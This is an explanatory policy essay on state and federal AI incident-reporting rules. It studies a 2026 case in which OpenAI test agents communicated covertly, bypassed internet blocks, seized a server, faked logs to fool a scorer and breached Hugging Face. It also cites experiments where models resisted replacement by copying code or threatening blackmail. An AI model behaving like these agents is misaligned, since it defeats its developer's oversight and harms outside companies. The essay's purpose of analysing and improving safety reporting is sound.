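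A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

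Under these conditions, a developer may have to report a minor injury but not a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars. If a frontier model controlling a warehouse robot stops obeying its operators and bruises a worker, the developer arguably has to report it, because the statute sets no minimum for "bodily injury". If an agent escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, nobody has to report it unless the agent also deceived its developer, because the loss is below $1 billion. The statute doesn't define "loss of control" either, so a company could dispute even the robot case.

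### Deception is the only trigger that can come before harm

The deception trigger can apply before anyone is hurt, but only if the model uses deception against its developer to try to subvert controls or monitoring. Deceiving a customer or another company does not count. The agent that reaches a server through a faulty access control and does nothing there has deceived nobody, so the developer would not have to report it to California. If the agent also altered the logs to hide its visit, the developer might have to report it. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so it too could have qualified only as deception.

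Even then, the event has to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the statute gives no method for judging that. US nuclear regulators calculate a probability and compare it with a fixed threshold. An AI developer has to decide whether a disaster with more than 50 casualties has become materially more likely, usually without a good estimate of how likely it was before. Suppose its best guess rises from 1 in 100,000 a year to 2 in 100,000. The risk has doubled but is still tiny, and two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the increase is material.

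The exception for evaluations is easier to defend. Researchers deliberately build tests that tempt models to deceive, and a duty to report every positive result would discourage them from running them. But those tests also produce much of the evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, supports its concern about loss of control with several results from research settings. In one experiment, a model due to be replaced inserted its own code where the new version was supposed to go. In another, Claude 4 indicated that it intended to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. A developer would probably not have to report either result, since the researchers had set up the situations on purpose.

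This exception does little harm as long as developers publish such results, as Anthropic did with the blackmail test. SB 53 also requires large developers (more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates) to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. And the exception is fairly narrow: it does not apply if a model deceives its developer during an ordinary coding test, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception.

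### Fifteen days from discovery

A developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the 15 days cannot start until someone has been hurt.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on 1 March 2027, and the developer finds out on 5 March. On 1 September attackers use the copy to disable a hospital's computers, which injures a patient. On 20 October the police tell the developer that the attackers probably used its model, and on 1 November its own analysis confirms this. California's reporting deadline is 16 November, 260 days after the theft. If the developer never learns which model the attackers used, there is no deadline.

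A shorter deadline applies if the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. It then has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This sounds like a warning rule, but the event must already be a critical safety incident. Except in cases of deception, somebody will usually be dead or injured by then. The committee's own example of an incident for the police is a developer's discovery that its model helped to develop a bioweapon. If nobody had released the weapon yet, it is hard to see which of the four kinds would apply. (Any sane company would call the police anyway.)

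The state's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The statute does not require the date of discovery, which the state needs to check whether the developer met the deadline, but officials could add it to the form. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must send updates.

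### What the Office of Emergency Services does with a report

Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters. Its page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's, but it has no deadline for doing so.

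The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 has no equivalent of NASA's alert bulletins, and it doesn't require anyone to warn other developers when one discovers a dangerous fault that their models probably share.

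From 1 January 2027, Cal OES has to send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and aggregated. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes that only a few companies and models may currently meet the thresholds, so the summary may have to be quite vague to keep anyone from guessing which company had the incident.

As of December 2026, the number of reports Cal OES has received does not seem to be public, and the portal's page gives no count. The first summary should include one, but a total of zero would be hard to interpret because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events happened but did not meet the definition, or that a company failed to report.

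Cal OES also has little power to act on the reports it receives. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the agency has no clear authority to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. It adds that both offices need access to specialised expertise. Cal OES could share an alarming report and ask questions, but it could not order a recall as NHTSA or the European Commission can.

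Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and much less for the biggest developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the law for ignoring it. The statute also offers nothing like the waiver that pilots get for reporting their mistakes.

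### Two other ways for the state to find out

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These risks include a model circumventing oversight. The committee considered this reporting particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model.

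These summaries could give earlier warning than the incident reports because they do not depend on anyone being hurt. The agent that reached the server might well appear in one. But the developer decides what is relevant, writes the assessment and summarises it, and the statute does not require it to list what went wrong. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made developers publish these assessments. The final version keeps the summaries confidential, which probably makes them franker but leaves Cal OES as almost the only outside reader.

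SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has been injured. Of the provisions in the state laws, this is the most similar to letting pilots report to NASA without asking their airline. However, it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. An engineer on another team who notices something strange would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of legal violations.

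The whistleblower chapter uses its own, slightly broader definition of a critical safety incident to identify which employees it protects. Under this definition, theft of model weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property, and the model need not exceed the compute threshold. The broader definition does not extend the developer's duty to report.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law, almost word for word. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and the Future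 of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that it exempts universities.

The largest difference is the deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The statute does not specify which applies if they fall on different days. The earlier one makes more sense, because otherwise a company could gain time by delaying its conclusion. In the example of the stolen weights, the police's information on 20 October would probably support a reasonable belief, so the report would be due on 23 October, more than three weeks before California's but still 236 days after the theft.

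New York is also better able than California to tell which developers should be reporting. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement names the developer's main owners and three people whom officials can contact, and must be renewed every two years. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Large developers share the cost of running the system, and each owes $1,000 for every day it fails to file. SB 53 gives Cal OES no such register or fee.

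The New York office will not publish a summary until 2028, but it can use that summary to recommend changes to the law. It may also consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, including information after an incident. That wording may be broad enough to cover some near misses, though a company would probably challenge such a rule in court. Every year, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but this required review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

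California and New York can both let developers comply by following a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. New York would still require a copy of every report made this way, but California might not receive one.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Act's definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of California and New York. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Large developers must also send the agency regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments.

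Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The annual audits begin in 2028. They could matter for incident reporting because someone outside the company will examine how it manages safety. In the nuclear industry, a 2024 inspection found a precursor that no operator had reported. Whether an AI auditor could do the same will depend on whether the auditor can see the company's logs and whether the audit covers incidents the company decided not to report.

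| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning of the incident |
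| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Developer files a disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois fines and the starting point of its deadline come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

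### The broader definitions that lawmakers dropped

The present definitions are narrower than several that came before them, including two that state legislatures passed.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. The bill defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The event could be a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, or unauthorised use of the model to cause or enable a critical harm.

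New York's legislature adopted a very similar list in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as first passed, defined a "safety incident" as a known case of critical harm or one of four events that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The events included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", unauthorised access to the weights, and the critical failure of any technical or administrative control. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

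The California bill that Newsom vetoed and the first New York version both covered uninstructed behaviour that caused no harm, as long as it showed that a catastrophe had become more likely. Under the New York version, the case of the agent that got past the access control would have been reportable if the developer concluded that it met that condition. New York's amendment then replaced that version's definition with California's four kinds of incident. Uninstructed behaviour now counts in both states only if it causes sufficient harm or involves deception of the developer.

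An earlier draft of SB 53 was broader. A July 2025 hearing analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a draft in which any unauthorised access to a model's weights was a critical safety incident, even if nobody was injured. Loss of control that damaged property also counted, as did deception outside an evaluation, whether or not it demonstrated catastrophic risk. Under that draft, the developer in the earlier example would have had to report the theft by 20 March, more than five months before the attack on the hospital.

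By September lawmakers had limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The committee lists this among the changes they made to address opponents' concerns, along with dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers also broadened the law by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, but narrowed it by requiring the damage to come from a single incident. The July draft had also counted a "scheme, or course of conduct". If a model carried out 30 cyberattacks that each cost $50 million, the July draft could have treated them as one catastrophe costing $1.5 billion. Under the final law, a company could argue that they were 30 separate incidents, each far too small to qualify.

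### Should the trigger be wider?

There are good reasons not to collect reports of every strange thing an AI agent does. If a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and go slightly beyond their instructions in one out of 10,000, that one company would have 36,500 such events a year. New York's first version would have excluded nearly all of them, because they do not show a higher risk of catastrophe. But someone at the company would have had to judge each one within 72 hours of learning of it, with a possible fine of $10 million for a mistake. The test was vague, and much harder to apply than checking whether anyone had died or been injured. A sensible lawyer would tell the company to report anything doubtful, and state officials would then have to find the few serious events among thousands of trivial ones.

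The burden of reporting is a weaker argument against these laws than it was in the EU, because they apply mainly to very large companies and California's form requires little more than a date and a short description. Monitoring models closely enough to notice incidents is more expensive, but a careful developer would do that anyway. Trade groups still raised the burden as an objection. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. CCIA also noted how much the reporting deadlines in California and New York differed, and they still do.

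Companies also have a legitimate interest in secrecy. A good report of a near miss might explain how an agent got around a safeguard or how an intruder reached the weights, which would help a thief or a rival. The legislature exempted reports from the public records law because it found that disclosure could threaten public safety. More reports would put more sensitive files on government computers, but California already accepts this risk for the internal-use summaries, which are likely to be at least as sensitive as a short incident report.

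The case for a wider trigger starts with the purpose of the reporting mechanism, which the committee described in September as having potential harms "identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes". Yet three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has already happened. One injury could still come before a disaster that kills thousands, so these triggers can provide some warning, but it comes late and depends on the developer tracing the injury back to its model. Arnold and Llerena also object that companies may have to settle contested questions before they know whether to report, and this objection is especially strong when the question is how much the risk of catastrophe has risen.

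Lawmakers could have kept the duty to report stolen weights and dropped the other triggers they removed. The risk of false alarms is a strong argument against requiring developers to report all uninstructed behaviour, but a weak one against requiring them to report stolen weights. Such thefts should be rare, developers can often confirm one without waiting to see what the thieves do, and the consequences may be impossible to reverse. A rule could exclude trivial cases, such as an employee opening a file without the right permission. The EU's Code of Practice already gives signatories five days to report a theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt, so telling California too would take them little extra work.

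Newsom's 2024 veto message also supports reporting incidents before anyone is hurt, perhaps unintentionally. He wanted regulation to rest on evidence, and objected that SB 1047 was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A record of thefts, failed controls and uninstructed behaviour would be some of the most useful evidence, and companies hold most of it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of generating such evidence for future policy, and says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A definition that usually requires an injury will produce very little of this evidence in years when nobody is hurt, when lawmakers would still have time to use it.

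## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026: warnings before the breach

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody was hurt. In the seven weeks before the breach, OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour three times. OpenAI later published a detailed timeline and let outside researchers read many of the agents' records, so this is an unusually good case for asking whether a reporting duty could have given warning.

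### From May to August

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task requires an agent to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, without many of the safeguards in its public products. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, but those using an unreleased research model did most of what followed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

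The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving notes for one another on an internal server, which nobody intended |
| 26 May | Agents get around a block on internet access. At about this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the notes and some of the forbidden internet access |
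| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator control of the server |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' activity. Staff discover the takeover and shut the server down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
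| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents with the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a second company and a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. On OpenAI's own systems, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

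Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week after the breach. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its own data.

### What OpenAI noticed, and what it made of it

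It helps to ask whether OpenAI detected each of the three earlier signs, whether staff understood it, whether any law required a report, and whether anyone outside the company could have used one.

OpenAI detected at least part of the behaviour in May, when a team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission. There is little sign that the company understood what this meant. In early July, its leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or why it mattered. California's law did not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the agents had not clearly deceived OpenAI. The EU's reporting duty probably did not apply either, because this happened during model training, which the AI Act mostly exempts.

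An earlier report might have helped Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents used login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online, and wrote files to its platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. It may have learned of the May activity only during its later investigation, in which case it could not have reported it in May. But a warning that agents were using exposed credentials would have given Hugging Face a reason to look for others and cancel them. In July, the agents found 14 more exposed credentials in a public dataset on its site.

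Detection worked well on 27 June. The alert came within a day of the agents taking over the server, and staff correctly traced it to agents using a message board and moving through the network. They still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI has not explained the decision in detail, but the alert may have been easy to dismiss because it was about hacking and came from a hacking test. No law clearly required a report, for much the same reasons as in May. An outside body with technical staff could have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages, but it would also have needed the power to pause the test or a company willing to listen.

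By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its servers. Staff understood the technical problem, removed the shared credential that the agents had misused, and blocked the route they had taken, but did not deal with the agents' behaviour. About a day after testing resumed, the agents were online again by a different route. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

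The July takeover comes closest to the EU Code of Practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. But the agents had attacked OpenAI's own server, and at least one of them used the unreleased model, so the company had good arguments for not reporting it.

OpenAI sent one report to an outsider at this point, telling the developer of the server software on 6 July about the flaw the agents had found. Software companies have long-standing customs for reporting flaws to one another, and the developer could use the information to protect its other customers. No comparable custom existed for reporting that a group of AI agents had found the flaw, exploited it and shared what they learned.

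The company concedes in its report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It has since begun monitoring the models' written reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Staff who receive an alert must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule would presumably have stopped the 27 June test.

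### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

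The agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The researchers could therefore describe in great detail what the agents did, but not why staff let the test continue. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

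The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Any investigation that depends on an invitation has this problem, unlike an NTSB crash investigation, which an airline cannot refuse.

### Why California said its threshold was not met

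The California legislature held a hearing on the incident on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Cal OES later told the newspaper that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office does not seem to have published its reasoning on each of the law's four kinds of incident. The rest of this section assumes the models involved were large enough to count as frontier models.

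**Access to model weights.** The agents got deep into OpenAI's systems on 19 July, but there is no public evidence that they copied or changed any weights. Even if they had, it would not have counted under the law without a death or bodily injury.

The agents' conduct fits the law's definition of a catastrophic risk quite well, since they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the harm falls short because nothing suggests casualties or losses near the law's thresholds.

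OpenAI lost control of its agents, in any ordinary sense of the phrase, for several days, but nobody died or was injured.

**Deception of the developer** comes much closer to applying, because it doesn't require an injury. It depends on whether the agents used deception against OpenAI's own controls or monitoring. Wijk and colleagues found that agents did extensive research into faking or deleting parts of their own activity records. In about 7% of the records the researchers evaluated, an agent had succeeded at least once, always on a small scale.

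The agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but believed the scorer would check their methods. OpenAI argues this was less serious than it sounds. It found little evidence that agents tried to mislead human reviewers, and none of the tampering it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. A company could therefore say that the agents cheated on a test but did not tamper with its monitoring.

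But the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and checking whether an agent has followed the rules is a kind of monitoring. The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. If that is right, the break-in was part of a plan to deceive OpenAI, which makes the case for reporting it much stronger.

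The exception for evaluations probably does not change this, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym measures hacking ability. Its designers wanted agents to exploit flaws in the target software, not to fake their records or attack another company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading of the exception is too broad.

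The law also requires the deception to have demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and "a critical shift in the security landscape". But the successful fakes were small, and the legal test covers only the risk shown by the deception, not by the whole incident. A reasonable official could decide either way, so the state's conclusion is defensible but less obvious than its brief statements suggest.

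A different ruling would not have produced a warning. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15-day reporting deadline was 4 August, two weeks after it told the public.

### What other companies then disclosed

Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release testing. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), none of these incidents triggered California's law. KQED had warned in July that silence from other developers, including Meta, did not mean they had nothing to disclose.

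It is unlikely that three companies independently had their first such incident and disclosed it at the same time. Some of them probably searched their records after OpenAI's announcement, or already knew of an incident and had not disclosed it. It is unclear from the public accounts which happened. The difference matters for policy because a reporting duty can reveal incidents that companies know about, but it can reveal unnoticed ones only if it also requires companies to look for them.

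OpenAI's incidents continued to emerge, including the takeover of the German wiki. In August the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. At the hearing that month, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, had said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the existing law.

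### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and sent OpenAI a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Bonta wants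 a court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The complaint also states that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of withholding details of the full set of incidents and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

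If the figure of 80 is right, it took an investigation to find a number that a broader reporting duty would have produced routinely. A competent agency should also be able to handle that many reports from one AI company, since the NRC screened about twice as many from nuclear plants in 2024. But the figure may rest on a narrow definition of "lost control", and a duty to report every uninstructed action would bring in far more reports.

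### Would a report have changed anything?

There is a good case that a report would have changed nothing. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had more information than any report would have contained and could have stopped the test immediately, but they did not. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also places the failure in the response. A report written that day would probably have described the activity as fairly normal for a hacking test, because that seems to be what staff believed. Cal OES would then have received it with no deadline for reading it and no clear power to intervene. Similarly, the manufacturer and the regulator both had the warning from Davis-Besse before the core at Three Mile Island was damaged.

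On the other hand, these were precursors in a strong sense, and may even have helped to cause the later breach. In May agents were already leaving notes on the same kind of server, getting online without permission and using other people's Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI says that the agents which set up the July message board had trained while the earlier one existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. An unnoticed near miss during AI training might make a later incident more likely, whereas one airline crew's near miss with a mountain does not make the next crew more likely to fly towards it.

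If a law had covered each sign and the reporting clock had started on the day OpenAI noticed it, OpenAI would also have had time to report before the Hugging Face intrusion began on 11 July.

| Sign noticed | Due within 72 hours | Due within 5 days | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |

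All three reports would have been due before the intrusion under a 72-hour or five-day deadline, but only the May report under California's 15-day deadline.

The wording of the trigger would have mattered even more than the deadline. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed bill would have covered the incident. It probably would have covered the July breach, but it is much less clear that it would have covered the earlier signs, because it required an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Staff who saw no need to stop a test were unlikely to conclude that it had increased that risk. A rule requiring a report when an agent gained internet access or administrator control against its developer's restrictions would have depended much less on their judgement.

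Such a rule might have helped even if no official ever read the report. Someone would have had to write down what the agents had done, and a lawyer or senior manager would probably have read it before it was sent. Part of the problem in early July was that people who knew about the message board had not made its importance clear to those in charge. A legal deadline is a crude remedy for that, but it might have worked. Someone might also have filled in the form quickly, without anyone thinking about it.

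Outsiders had more to gain from a report than the state did. Hugging Face could have looked for exposed credentials, and other developers could have checked their own tests for agents communicating or going online without permission. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour. One method it suggests, according to The Decoder, is to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Such an investigation in June might have found that training was rewarding agents for getting around restrictions, but it would have needed OpenAI's cooperation, a lot of computing power and probably more than the six weeks between the first sign and the breach.

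## Near-miss reporting for AI: the US federal definitions of 2026 and proposals to make it mandatory

In October 2026, three US agencies published definitions that companies are not required to use. The definitions would probably have covered all three signs OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face breach.

Three federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026): the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Throughout, it uses the Trump administration's term for AI in general, "super intelligence" (SI).

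### Control incidents and control near misses

A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. It can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. The limits can be "explicit or implicit", so an action can count even if the operator did not foresee and forbid it. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

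"Near miss" therefore has a different meaning here than in aviation, where it means an event that was nearly an accident. A control near miss is nearly a loss of control, which may itself do no damage. If an agent gets past a faulty access control, reaches a server and does nothing there, that is a near miss in the ordinary sense, but under the federal definitions it is a full control incident, assuming it counts as significant. It would be a control near miss if the agent had found the fault and a monitor had stopped it from getting through.

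An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. An adversary can direct an agent by planting a backdoor in the model or by prompt injection, which hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. They compare a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, with a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers, but a control incident may involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and movements of machinery.

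The distinction makes sense because an agent that follows malicious instructions needs a different fix from one that oversteps without them. But it is awkward as a reporting trigger, because on the first day an operator may know only that its agent sent files to a stranger. Finding out whether a hidden instruction caused this could take weeks. A reporting law could avoid the problem by covering both kinds of event and leaving the cause to a follow-up report.

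There is a further difficulty, which is that the operator sets the limits. Suppose two companies run the same test with the same agent. One tells the agent to use only a practice website, and the other tells it to get the form submitted by any means. If the agent submits the form on a real website, the first company clearly has a control incident and the second can argue that it has none. The reference to implicit limits helps, since the second company presumably didn't want fake forms sent to a real office either, but a law that relied on this definition would give companies a reason to write vague instructions. (The guidance asks for clear ones.)

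The meaning of "significant" is also unsettled. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. An NSA press release (2026) adds to the uncertainty by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". Under that wording, the agent that reached the server and did nothing might not count, although the guidance itself does not require real-world impacts.

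### From detection to notifying the government

The ten practices fall into five stages. To prepare, a company should give agents only the access they need, restrict their internet access, find channels they could use to communicate secretly, and rehearse its response. It should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit security flaws. To detect incidents, it should monitor for unexpected activity and check that its monitors work. It should respond by preserving and analysing evidence and shutting down the activity, and recover by strengthening containment before letting agents resume.

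At the reporting stage, the guidance calls for the company to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes channels for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about near misses as well as incidents. The guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports. Senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Involving executives in such decisions would have been useful at OpenAI in early July.

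The White House has used much firmer language. On 9 October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report any incident with their models immediately and repair the damage promptly, according to Hoefer. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, quotes the task force as calling this "not optional". But the task force's statement does not create a legal duty backed by penalties, even if companies that want the government's goodwill have good reason to comply.

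At its first formal meeting, a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. No final design seems to be public as of early December. NIST is working on related questions, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work. For now, a US company that discovers a control incident has voluntary practices to follow and some federal contacts, and it faces a demand to disclose immediately.

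### Anthropic's disclosures as test cases

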